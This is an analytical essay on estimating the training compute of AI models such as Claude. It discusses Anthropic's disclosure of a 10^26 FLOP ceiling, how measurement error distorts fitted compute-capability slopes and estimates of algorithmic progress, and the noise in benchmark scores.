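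Companies normally keep such figures secret from competitors. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish accepted that disclosure was a competitive disadvantage but thought the matter had become too important to regulation to keep quiet about. Anthropic was arguing for a lower compute threshold at the time, and the statement supported that argument. This helps to explain why Anthropic published a round upper limit instead of a table, but it is no reason to doubt the statement.

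Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved very fast. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he argues that these improvements account for most of the recent gains in capability, and that compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. If he is right, the benchmark method will overestimate the compute behind Claude models. A tracker who starts from the size of Anthropic's clusters can also err by assigning too much of the clusters' time to the final run and too little to experiments.

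The LessWrong user backslashN took the statement to mean that Anthropic's frontier models mostly stay below 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov replied that it concerns most of the models released in 2026, including small and cheap ones. If a company released six small models and four frontier models in a year, the statement would be true if all the small ones and just two of the frontier ones were below the limit. Nesov thinks Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He expects that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less, and possibly Opus 5.0. These are guesses, since Anthropic did not name the models.

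It also explained only one point about its accounting. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified on X that the figure covers post-training, including reinforcement learning. This makes the disclosure stronger, because pre-training alone must have used less than the limit. If post-training made up a third of a model's total, for example, pre-training took less than 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Two other accounting choices could matter as much. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI both make new models by continuing to pre-train existing ones. Epoch AI counts the compute of a pretrained base model towards the total of any model built on it. If Anthropic counted only the additional training, a model could be below 10²⁶ FLOP by its accounting and above it by Epoch AI's. The number format used in training is also unknown. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, but a developer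 that converted everything to 16-bit equivalents would report half as many operations as Epoch AI for a run entirely in 8-bit.

Because of these gaps, the statement conflicts with very few published estimates. An upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP contradicts a record labelled Likely only if its value is above 10²⁷, and one labelled Speculative only if its value is above 3.1 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the statement does not cover that model because it came out in 2025. If the true total for Opus 4 was 7 × 10²⁵, the estimate was too high by a factor of two, which is a small error for a speculative estimate. Epoch AI also cannot turn the statement into database entries without guessing which models it describes.

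### What the loss curves add

Kaplan also published the loss of Anthropic's models at the end of pre-training, before reinforcement learning begins. These figures allow a rough check on the method of estimating compute from capability scores. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, according to 机器之心, yet their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index are 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The simplest explanation is that the three models had much the same pre-training and that later training accounts for the difference in scores. Someone estimating compute from the scores would have inferred considerably more for 3.7 Sonnet than for 3.5 Sonnet.

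OpenAI's models show the same pattern more strongly. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have nearly identical losses of about 0.904, and o3 is barely lower at 0.902, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI was right not to apply its benchmark method to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876) but also a much lower score (137). Its low loss fits the hardware evidence that it had an exceptionally large pre-training run.

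Loss can't replace a compute figure, however. Better data and algorithms lower it too, and it doesn't show how much compute reinforcement learning used. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the two companies measure loss on different datasets, so a Claude model and a GPT model with the same loss may not have been trained similarly.

### How Nesov revised his estimate

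Nesov's earlier guess for the Opus 4 series, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, came from a chain of inferences that began with the prices customers pay.

Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens. If about 70% of that was gross margin, Anthropic spent roughly $1.50 on the computing. Passing a token through a model with N active parameters takes about 2N FLOP. For a chip with peak speed S, utilisation U and a cost of h dollars per second, the cost of processing one input token is therefore

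cost = 2N × h / (S × U)

and an estimator who knows the cost can solve for N. To get from parameters to training compute, Nesov assumed that Anthropic had chosen the most economical amount of data for a model of that size. He put this at r = 120 training tokens per active parameter for a mixture-of-experts model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time. Published experiments suggest that such a model needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as one that uses all its parameters. With D = rN, the 6ND rule becomes

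C = 6rN²

Because N is squared, any error factor in the first half of the chain is squared in the compute estimate. If the margin was 60% instead of 70%, the computing cost was $2.00, which makes the model a third larger and training compute 78% higher. Overestimating utilisation by 50% makes compute 2.25 times too high in Nesov's chain, compared with 1.5 times in the ordinary chip-time method.

The disclosure gave him a reason to think the estimate was too high, but he couldn't tell from it which assumption was wrong. He could have kept 120 tokens per parameter and halved the size of the model, but to match a model that small to Anthropic's prices and margins, he would have needed a utilisation of about 0.3 instead of the 0.6–0.7 he had been using. He settled on a combination of smaller changes.

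| Assumption | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation when serving customers | 0.6–0.7 | about 0.4 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Hardware for the training run | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Pre-training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The smaller model and lower token ratio explain the fourfold drop, and so do the hardware figures. Half as many chips, each working at half the speed in 16-bit, do a quarter of the work in the same time. At 40% utilisation, the old guess implies a training run of 88 days and the new one 85. In the hardware calculation, the change of number format alone accounts for a factor of two, so an estimator who knew the exact number of chips and the exact length of the run could still have been wrong by that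 much.

If pre-training took the revised 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the total was below 10²⁶, post-training added less than 37% to the pre-training compute. This is plausible for some of the models but less clearly so for those with the most reinforcement learning. If Anthropic kept training the same base model for successive releases, as Nesov suspects, the later versions were trained on more data than the economical amount, and the formula with a fixed r no longer applies to them.

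### Errors that models share

Nesov also lowered his forecast for 2027 after correcting his figures for the Opus 4 series. He had expected the first pre-training run of a 2027 frontier model to use 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit numbers, but he now expected the large run that Anthropic had postponed to January 2027 to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit. The reduction was again a factor of four, because both forecasts depended on similar assumptions about how Anthropic trains its models.

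Separate intervals for each model don't show whether the models' errors are shared. Suppose a tracker lists eight models from one developer, each with a 90% interval of a factor of ten either way. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, the chance that all eight estimates are too high is 1 in 256. If all eight depend on one assumption about the developer's efficiency, and that assumption accounts for the whole error, the chance is 1 in 2. The published intervals would be identical in both cases. In practice an error is probably part shared and part individual, and a tracker could report the two parts separately, with one interval for the developer's shared error and a narrower one for each model's individual error. The database has only one label per record, so it can't show this split. A shared error also distorts a fitted line more than the same amount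 of independent scatter.

McCandlish's remark implies that the shared part of the error makes estimates for Anthropic's models too high. IT之家 reports that he believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he concedes that he cannot see their figures. In Epoch AI's own test, the benchmark method similarly overestimated the training compute of DeepSeek-V2, an efficient model, by a factor of 4.6. For GPT-4.5, however, the figure on Epoch AI's list is about a quarter of what the hardware evidence suggests, so it is probably too low. Scaling down every estimate for closed models would therefore be a mistake, because a correction that improved the Claude estimates could make the OpenAI ones worse.

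### Testing the confidence labels

A set of 90% intervals is well calibrated if about nine in ten contain the true value. A handful of disclosures is too few to show whether Epoch AI's labels meet that standard. If developers disclosed the totals for five models, all five would fall inside their intervals 59% of the time if the intervals captured 90% of true values, and 17% of the time if they captured only 70%. If 18 of 20 disclosed totals fell inside their intervals, a 95% confidence interval for the true capture rate would still run from 68% to 99%. With 45 of 50, it would run from 78% to 97%.

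Those calculations assume that the cases are independent, which is not true when estimates share errors. If success has a correlation of 0.5 between any two estimates for the same developer's models, twenty of that developer's models provide about as much information as two independent ones. A complete table of Claude totals would help a lot in correcting the Claude records, but it would be close to a single test of the labels.

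The models with known training compute totals are also an unrepresentative sample. Open developers publish figures for models that outsiders could have estimated well from the other published details, which makes estimates look more accurate than they are. A secretive developer has the most reason to comment when outsiders are badly wrong and the mistake affects an argument it cares about, as happened with Anthropic. Those cases probably make estimates look less accurate than they are, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

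Testing whether the widest label, Speculative, is too wide would take fewer cases. A Speculative interval covers a nearly thousandfold range, so the true value will rarely fall outside it, and counting how often it falls inside is a weak test. The size of the errors is more informative. If the errors follow a bell curve with the standard deviation that the label implies, about half of the estimates should be off by more than a factor of four. The chance that ten independent estimates would all be within a factor of four is then about 1 in 1,000, so that result would be strong evidence against the label. The few comparisons available for closed models hint that the label is too wide, but most of them compare one estimate with another rather than with a true total.

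A proper test would compare totals from several developers with estimates that trackers had fixed before the disclosure, under one set of counting rules. Developers would have to provide figures for all their models in a given period, or for a random selection, so that they could not choose the flattering ones. The totals could stay confidential. An auditor or regulator with access to them could compare them with Epoch AI's records and publish only the share that fell inside each kind of interval and the average error for each developer.

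Trackers could run a weaker version of this test now. One person could take openly documented models such as Llama 3.1 405B, keep only the kind of detail the press reports about closed models, and ask someone else to estimate the compute and label their confidence in the estimate. The estimators might recognise a famous model, and open developers may train differently from closed ones. But the exercise would measure how well people judge the uncertainty of their estimates when the evidence is vague, which neither the 2022 comparison of methods nor the December 2026 disclosure did.

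## What error in compute does to a fitted slope and correlation

The effect of compute errors on a compute–capability fit depends on the kind of error as well as its size. Random errors in compute make the fitted line too flat, and adding models to the sample does not correct this. Other kinds of error leave the slope unchanged, steepen it, or make the fit look tighter than it should.

### Why random error flattens the line

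Let x be a model's true log₁₀ compute and w the recorded value. In the simplest case w = x + u, where u is classical error, meaning random error added to the true value and independent of it. Leaving out error in the scores, the equation given earlier for a plotted point becomes

score = a + b·w + (e − b·u)

where e is again the model's real departure from the line. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, finds the right slope only if the bracket is unrelated to w. Here the two are related, because an overestimate raises w and lowers the bracket. Models with overestimated compute therefore tend to lie at the right of the plot, below the true line, and models with underestimated compute at the left, above it. Both groups tilt the fitted line towards the horizontal.

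The least-squares slope is the covariance of score and w divided by the variance of w. The error adds nothing to the covariance, which stays at b·var(x), but it raises the variance of w to var(x) + var(u). In a large sample the fitted slope therefore tends to

λb, where λ = var(x) / (var(x) + var(u))

Carroll and Ruppert (2002) give this derivation in *Introduction and Outline*, their notes for a short course on measurement error. They call λ the reliability ratio, which is the share of the variance in recorded log compute that comes from true compute. The shrinking of the slope is called attenuation. The error also multiplies the correlation by √λ and R² by λ. In the course's simulated example, x and u both have a variance of 1, so λ is 0.5. The fitted slope is about 0.5 instead of the true 1, and R² falls from 0.90 to 0.45.

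Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) point out in *Reflection on modern methods* that a larger sample does not correct attenuation and only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong slope. They add that attenuation describes the average over many repetitions of a study. In one small dataset, chance can make the estimated slope steeper than the true one, and if researchers report only the noisy slopes that reach statistical significance, the reported ones will tend to be too steep. A test of whether the slope is zero remains valid, however, because λb is zero only when b is.

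Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, related compute to performance in computer vision and warned that errors in their compute estimates could have attenuated the result. They expected minor errors to have little effect because compute in their data varied by more than four orders of magnitude. The formula supports this expectation, giving a λ of 0.98 when compute is spread evenly over four orders of magnitude (a standard deviation of 1.15) and errors stay within a factor of two 90% of the time (a standard deviation of 0.18). The same argument fails for a sample with less variation or larger errors.

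### What the confidence labels imply

If the errors are normally distributed on the log scale, Epoch AI's three confidence labels correspond to standard deviations of 0.29, 0.61 and 0.91 orders of magnitude. The reliability ratios below are illustrative and were calculated from those figures, not published by Epoch AI. They assume all the error is classical, and they compare a sample whose true log compute has a standard deviation of 1.0 with a group of frontier models whose true log compute has a standard deviation of 0.3. The slopes assume a true slope of 10 points per order of magnitude.

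| Label on every model | Error (standard deviation) | λ, wide sample | Fitted slope | λ, frontier only | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 0.92 | 9.2 | 0.52 | 5.2 |
| Likely | 0.61 | 0.73 | 7.3 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

The errors are the same size in both samples, but in the wide sample they are small compared with the real differences between models. There, with Likely labels, a model recorded at ten times the compute of another probably did use a lot more. Among frontier models, the real differences are so small that most of a tenfold gap in the records would be error. Error would also raise the standard deviation of recorded compute in such a group to 0.68, from a true value of 0.3.

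A reliability ratio from one dataset therefore cannot be reused in another, even if both were measured the same way. Carroll and Ruppert illustrate this with two American nutrition studies that used the same food questionnaire. The variance of the difference between repeated answers, which reflects error, was 47 in one study and 45 in the other. The variance of their sum, which also reflects real differences in diet, was 152 in the first study and 296 in the second.

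The table also shows how a fit could produce a false plateau. Compute for open models tends to be well documented and to vary widely, whereas compute for closed frontier models is poorly documented and falls in a narrow range. If the open models match the first row of the wide sample and the closed ones match the last row of the frontier sample, the fitted slopes are 9.2 and 1.0. A researcher could conclude that extra compute had almost stopped helping at the frontier, although the true slope is 10 in both groups.

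In a narrow sample, range restriction and measurement error both lower the correlation. If the real scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation with perfect compute figures is 0.89 in the wide sample and 0.51 among the frontier models, a drop that comes from range restriction. Likely-sized errors reduce the two figures to 0.76 and 0.23. To have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 27 frontier models with perfect compute figures but about 150 with Likely ones, which is more frontier models than exist.

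The frontier columns apply to models whose true compute is similar, such as the flagship models that leading developers release in one year. A researcher might instead narrow the wide sample by dropping every model with recorded compute below some cut-off. The correlation then falls, but if true compute and its errors are both normally distributed, the slope stays at about λb, with the wide sample's λ, because the selection uses the recorded value itself.

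### Typical values in place of individual ones

Some estimators record a typical value because they don't know the individual one. This produces Berkson error, where the true value equals the recorded value plus an error that is independent of the recorded value:

x = w + u

Substituting this into score = a + b·x + e gives score = a + b·w + (e + b·u). The term in brackets is now unrelated to w, so least squares finds the right slope, but the scatter grows. With a wide sample, Likely-sized errors and the same 5 points of real scatter, the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.71 while the slope stays at 10.

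Freedman (2018), in *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology*, gives the example of occupational studies that assign every worker in a group the group's average exposure. Training compute estimates have a similar error if a tracker has the exact chip-time of every model but assumes 40% utilisation throughout. Actual utilisation varies around the assumed figure, so the error is Berkson. If the true average is 35%, every estimate is also too high by the same factor, but this only moves the fitted line sideways. Besiroglu and colleagues similarly note that counting only the final training run would not bias their slope if that run were a constant fraction of the total compute used to develop each model.

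Miscounting the chips in a cluster is closer to classical error, because the tracker starts from the real number and misreads it. Many compute estimates combine a misread quantity with an assumed one, so the table may overstate the attenuation. The labels don't separate the two kinds of error, but if half the error variance behind a Likely label were Berkson, λ in the wide sample would be 0.82 instead of 0.73.

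Estimators may also hedge, putting unusually large models too low and unusually small ones too high. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, describe this kind of systematic error with the equation w = ψ + θx + u, where ψ is a constant shift and a θ below 1 means that the records compress real differences. The fitted slope then tends to

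b × θ·var(x) / (θ²·var(x) + var(u))

With θ = 0.8 and Confident-sized random errors, the fitted slope in the wide sample is 11 when the true slope is 10. Keogh and White note that repeated measurements cannot reveal θ. If two trackers both hedge, their estimates will be wrong even though they agree.

### Compute inferred from the scores

The outcome-linked error that arises when trackers infer compute from benchmarks is an example of what epidemiologists call differential error. Carroll and Ruppert show where it enters the calculation:

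cov(score, w) = b·cov(x, w) + cov(e, w)

The last term is zero under classical error but positive when compute is inferred from benchmark scores, because a model with a high e then also gets too high a compute estimate.

In the wide sample with perfect compute figures, the true slope of 10 and the 5 points of real scatter give an R² of 0.80. If a tracker then replaces the compute figures for half the models with values inferred from their scores, using the correct line, those models land exactly on the line. R² rises to 0.90, although half of the compute figures are now less accurate. Among the frontier models, R² rises from 0.26 to 0.63. The slope stays at 10 in both cases, so checking it would not expose the problem. If the tracker had used a line with the wrong slope, the inferred points would also shift the fitted slope towards the wrong value.

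Excluding such estimates, as Epoch AI advises, does not remove every outcome-linked error. One can arise even if the tracker makes the estimate before any scores exist. Van Smeden and colleagues give a medical example, in which people with a strong family history of a disease report that history more accurately and are also more likely to develop the disease later. Similarly, a developer with unusually good engineers might achieve both higher utilisation and better algorithms. A tracker who assumes average utilisation would then underestimate the compute of the models that score furthest above the line, which makes the developer's algorithms look even better than they are.

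### Errors shared within one developer

If all of a developer's estimates depend on one wrong assumption, its models all shift in the same direction along the compute axis. A fourfold overestimate moves them 0.60 log10 units to the right. If the slope is 10 points per unit, this puts them 6 points lower relative to the line, and the developer looks a quarter as efficient as it is.

Averaging over a developer's models reduces error less when the models share some of that error. If half of the error variance in a developer's Likely estimates is shared, the average error over eight of its models has a standard deviation of 0.46, compared with 0.61 for a single model. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.21.

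The shared part of the error can also change the slope for the whole sample, and unlike classical error, it can push the slope in either direction. Suppose a sample has a cluster of open models at 10²⁴ FLOP and a cluster of one closed developer's models at 10²⁶, with average scores 20 points apart. The true slope is 10 points per order of magnitude. If the compute estimates for the closed models are four times too high, the gap in compute grows from 2 to 2.6 orders of magnitude and the slope falls to 7.7. If they are four times too low, the slope rises to 14.

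*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses a design that would be sensitive to errors in compute. It relates the logarithm of a model's error to the logarithm of its compute, with separate terms for each period and developer, and converts those terms into compute factors. The conversion divides a developer's advantage by the slope. If the fit uses scores instead of model error, an advantage of d points corresponds to a factor of 10^(d/b) in compute, where b is the slope.

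The developer terms absorb any constant shift in a developer's compute estimates, so this shared error does not bias the slope, but it then appears as a difference in efficiency. The terms also leave only the variation within each developer to determine the slope. This variation is narrower, so errors in individual estimates distort the slope more. If these errors reduce λ to 0.73, a real fourfold efficiency advantage over a rival with the same average compute appears as a 6.7-fold one. The study collected token counts from developers' own pages and release papers, which should keep errors small for the models it covers. It also found similar company effects when it modelled time in other ways. This is reassuring about the time terms, but it cannot reveal errors in compute because every version uses the same compute figures.

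### Adding the release date

To separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, researchers often fit both compute and release date:

score = a + b·x + g·t + e

Here t is the release date in years, and g is how many points scores rise each year at constant compute. Dividing g by b gives algorithmic progress in orders of magnitude of compute per year. Release dates are known almost exactly, but error in compute still biases the estimate of g.

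This happens because compute has grown over time. Let h be its growth in orders of magnitude a year. Carroll and Ruppert give the general result, which in this notation says that the fit tends to

fitted compute slope = λ₁b

fitted date slope = g + (1 − λ₁)·b·h

where λ₁ = var(x given t) / (var(x given t) + var(u)). The first term, var(x given t), is the variance in true log compute that remains after allowing for the release date. It is smaller than var(x), so λ₁ is smaller than λ, and adding the date makes attenuation worse. The credit that compute loses goes to the date.

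For example, let b be 10 and g be 5, so that true algorithmic progress is 0.5 orders of magnitude, or 3.2-fold, a year. Compute grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, about the rate Sevilla and colleagues found for 2010 to 2022. True log compute has a variance of 1.0, of which 0.3 remains after controlling for the date.

| | No error | Confident | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | 1 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
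| Fitted compute slope | 10 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Fitted date slope | 5 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Implied algorithmic progress per year | 3.2-fold | 6.6-fold | about 80-fold |

All three fits give the correct total gain of 11.5 points a year, which is the date slope plus 0.65 times the compute slope. The error affects only how that gain is divided between compute and date. Algorithmic progress is the date slope divided by the compute slope, and the error raises the date slope and lowers the compute slope. Because this ratio is on a log scale, even Confident-sized errors double the estimated yearly factor.

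The same formula applies to comparisons between developers. If a developer's models use ten times as much compute as its rivals', part of the resulting lead appears in the fit's developer term, where it looks like the effect of better methods.

One way to avoid the problem is to estimate the compute slope from models with published compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) does this for the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task an AI model can complete. It takes the effect of compute from two open families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and calculates

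algorithmic progress = (yearly growth in capability / effect of compute) − yearly growth in compute

with everything on a log scale. Its estimate is about 3.5-fold a year. Little random error should enter the effect of compute this way, but the paper itself advises caution in applying a figure from two families to other models.

The last term still relies on Epoch AI's estimates, and an error in them that changed over time would bias the answer in the opposite direction. If trackers were right about frontier compute at the start of a two-year period but four times too high at the end, they would overstate its growth by 0.30 orders of magnitude a year. True progress of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year would then appear as 0.2, or 1.6-fold a year.

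Ho and colleagues checked their own estimate by looking for pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one's capability with less compute. This needs no fitted slope, but each comparison contains two compute errors. If both models are labelled Likely and the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio of their compute is a factor of 26 either way. A researcher who looks for the model that reached a given score with the least recorded compute will also tend to find one whose recorded compute is too low, which exaggerates progress. Averaging over many pairs would reduce the random errors but not this selection bias.

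### Correcting the slope

Every standard correction needs an estimate of var(u), the variance of the error. The best source is a subsample with known true values, followed by repeated measurements with independent errors, and then evidence from similar studies. For compute, true values are available mainly for open models, whose estimates are unusually good, and independent repeats are scarce. The gap between the two estimates for Grok-2 would imply an error standard deviation of only 0.18, but the trackers may share errors that do not show up in the gap. Researchers usually have to rely on the confidence labels, which are themselves judgements.

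Regression calibration replaces each recorded value with the best prediction of the true one. In a simple linear fit with classical error, this moves every w towards the sample average by the factor λ:

predicted x = average of w + λ × (w − average of w)

Using these predictions gives the same slope as dividing the original slope by λ. Freedman explains that the method works because these predictions have Berkson error, which does not bias the slope. The method requires the original error to be unrelated to the score once true compute is known, so it cannot correct estimates inferred from benchmarks.

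The correction works well in a wide sample but badly in a narrow one. The table below applies it to the two Likely samples from earlier, where the uncorrected slopes were 7.3 and 2.0 and the true slope is 10. The errors have a 90% interval of a factor of 10, but the researcher may assume a different interval.

| Assumed 90% interval | Corrected slope, wide sample | Corrected slope, frontier only |
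|---|---|---|
| Factor of 8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| Factor of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Factor of 12 | 10.6 | 31 |
| Factor of 14 | 11.3 | no solution |

In the last case, the assumed error variance is larger than the total variance of the recorded values, which would make the variance of true compute negative. If recorded compute in a group varies less than the error its labels imply, either the labels are too wide or much of the error is shared or Berkson.

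Even with the correct error variance, the corrected slope is less certain than the original one. Carroll and Ruppert describe a study of saturated fat and breast cancer in which error made up more than three-quarters of the relevant variance in measured fat intake. Correction changed the coefficient from −0.97 to −4.67, with a 95% interval from −10.37 to −1.38. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* states the general rule that knowing the error distribution lets a statistician remove the bias but not recover the lost precision.

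In simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), the researcher adds random error to the recorded values, refits the line, and repeats this for several amounts of added error. The slope shrinks as the error grows. The researcher then fits a curve to this trend and extends it back to zero total error. SIMEX assumes that the error is classical and that its variance is known, and the result depends on the shape of the curve. With a quadratic curve through the slopes for added error variance of zero, one and two times the original, SIMEX would correct the slope from 7.3 to 9.4 in the wide Likely sample, but only from 2.0 to 3.4 in the frontier sample.

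*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) compared the two methods on simulated medical data and found the same weakness. With correct information about the error variance, SIMEX had a median bias of −19%, compared with 0.8% for regression calibration, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time in the median case. Regression calibration was generally unbiased when reliability was above 0.2 but became unstable around that level. The Likely frontier sample has a reliability of 0.20, so neither method would be safe there.

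Deming regression fits a line while allowing for error on both axes. The researcher supplies the ratio of the two error variances. The method assumes that every point would lie exactly on the line if there were no measurement error, but compute–capability points would not, because developers differ in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose scores have a measurement error of 2 points, on top of the 5 points of real scatter, and the researcher counts only the measurement error. Deming regression then gives a slope of 12.3 instead of 10 in the wide Likely sample, and 37 in the frontier sample. Counting the real scatter as part of the vertical error fixes this, but the researcher then also has to know how large that scatter is.

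Keogh and White note that classical error makes a curve look straighter than it is, so the bends of an S-shaped benchmark curve would partly disappear. Statisticians have not settled on the best way to correct for error in curved relationships. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* describes the design of a blinded comparison of the available methods.

A Bayesian model is the most flexible option, because it treats each AI model's true compute as unknown and estimates it together with the slope. The researcher specifies how scores depend on true compute, how recorded compute depends on true compute, and how true compute varies across AI models. Each record can have its own error width, and records from the same developer can share an error. The Bayesian model can also use a disclosure such as Anthropic's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, if the researcher knows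 which AI models it covers, and can treat the widths of the confidence labels as uncertain. This flexibility requires more assumptions, and in a small frontier sample the result may depend largely on the assumed spread of true compute and the assumed size of the errors.

Nab and Groenwold recommend a simpler sensitivity analysis when no validation data exist. The researcher chooses a range of plausible error variances, corrects the slope for each, and reports all the results. In their example of blood pressure and kidney function, the uncorrected effect was 1.18 and the corrected values ran from 1.75 to 2.38, so the correction did not change the conclusion that there was an association. The same procedure applied to the table above would give a usable range for the wide sample, from 9.4 to 11.3. For the frontier sample, the corrected slopes start at 5.7 and have no upper limit, so Likely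 estimates for those models are too imprecise to establish how much capability rises with each extra order of magnitude of compute.

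## Experiments on noise and contamination in benchmark scores

Random error in the scores does less harm to a compute–capability fit than random error in compute. Suppose the compute figures are perfect and v is again the error in the recorded score. The equation for a plotted point becomes

score = a + b·x + (e + v)

If v is unrelated to compute, the bracket is unrelated to x, and least squares estimates the slope without bias. The noise only widens the scatter. In the wide sample used above, with a slope of 10 and 5 points of real scatter, R² is 0.80. Score errors with a standard deviation of 5 points lower it to 0.67, and a researcher then needs twice as many models to estimate the slope as precisely. Adding models makes up for this lost precision, but it does not reduce attenuation.

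Score errors bias the fit when they change with compute or release date, and this pattern matters more than their size. If larger models memorise more test questions and gain 2 undeserved points for each order of magnitude of compute, the fitted slope is 12 instead of 10. If newer models gain 1 undeserved point a year, that gain appears as progress at constant compute in a fit with a date term. In the earlier example, apparent algorithmic progress rises from 3.2-fold to 4.0-fold a year.

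### Ceilings

The ceiling on percentage scores causes an error of this kind. On the invented benchmark used earlier (half marks at 10²⁴ FLOP and a steepness of 2), a typical model scores 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP, 88% at 10²⁵ and 98% at 10²⁶. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 38 points and the second adds 10, only because the models are at different positions on the curve.

Researchers can straighten the curve by replacing the score p with its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). This works if the maximum score is 100%, but Ho and colleagues note that mistakes in a benchmark can lower the maximum, and that random guessing on four-option questions raises the minimum to 25%. If the invented benchmark's answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 95%. The model at 10²⁶ FLOP then scores 93%, which a model with about a fifth of its compute would score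 if the key had no errors. Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the slope in log-odds falls from 2 to 1.4. A small share of bad questions therefore badly distorts comparisons among strong models, while hardly affecting weak ones.

New and harder tests put off this problem for a while. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

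### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have written. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. A score of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points, and a 95% interval from about 86% to 94%. If a researcher has only the total scores of two models near 90%, the standard error of the difference is 3.0 points, so gaps smaller than 5.9 points, including those advertised in many launch announcements, are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

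The standard error is larger in the middle of the scale, at 3.6 percentage points for a score of 50%, but a percentage point near the top corresponds to a larger difference in capability. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.2 per point of a capability index, sampling error on 198 questions amounts to 0.7 index points for a model scoring 50%, 1.2 at 90% and 2.5 at 98%.

The formula is an approximation based on the central limit theorem (CLT), and it relies on n being large. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* argues that the formula usually gives error bars that are far too narrow on small, specialised benchmarks. In the extreme case, a model that answers 30 out of 30 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, yet a model with a true success rate of 90% would also get all 30 right about 4% of the time.

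The questions may also not be independent. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) allows for this by grouping related questions when calculating standard errors. In results from Anthropic's models, this raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth.

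Comparing two models question by question reduces the sampling error in the difference between their scores. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so part of the error is common to both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of ρ across questions, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a fraction ρ. Miller also recommends averaging each model's score over several answers to each question, because a language model's answers vary between attempts. For a 198-question test of medium difficulty, Miller calculates that going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest gap a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The calculation uses a larger variance than Miller's assumed correlation of 0.5 implies. The corrected gaps are 12.9 and 6.8 points, which makes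 the case for repetition slightly stronger.

Miller advises against removing the variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. On a true-or-false test, the model would then always correctly answer a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always miss one it used to get right 40% of the time. In Miller's example this triples the variance between questions, which repeating the questions cannot reduce.

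### Repeated runs, prompts and tools

Miller set out the theory but did not measure how much repeated answers matter. Wang (2025) measured this in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, using millions of answers and more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently across attempts, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, data noise was typically less than half the prediction noise.

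HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 problems. Wang finds that for two models scoring about 50%, a difference in total score between single runs must be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing the scores problem by problem lowers that threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. In another example, two versions of a model, both trained further from the same starting point, were compared on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. With paired scores from a single run, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual cut-off for significance. Averaging over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

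Wang also offers the rule of thumb that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference between two single runs is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Two models scoring around 90% on GPQA Diamond therefore need to be about 4.2 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant, compared with 5.9 points without pairing.

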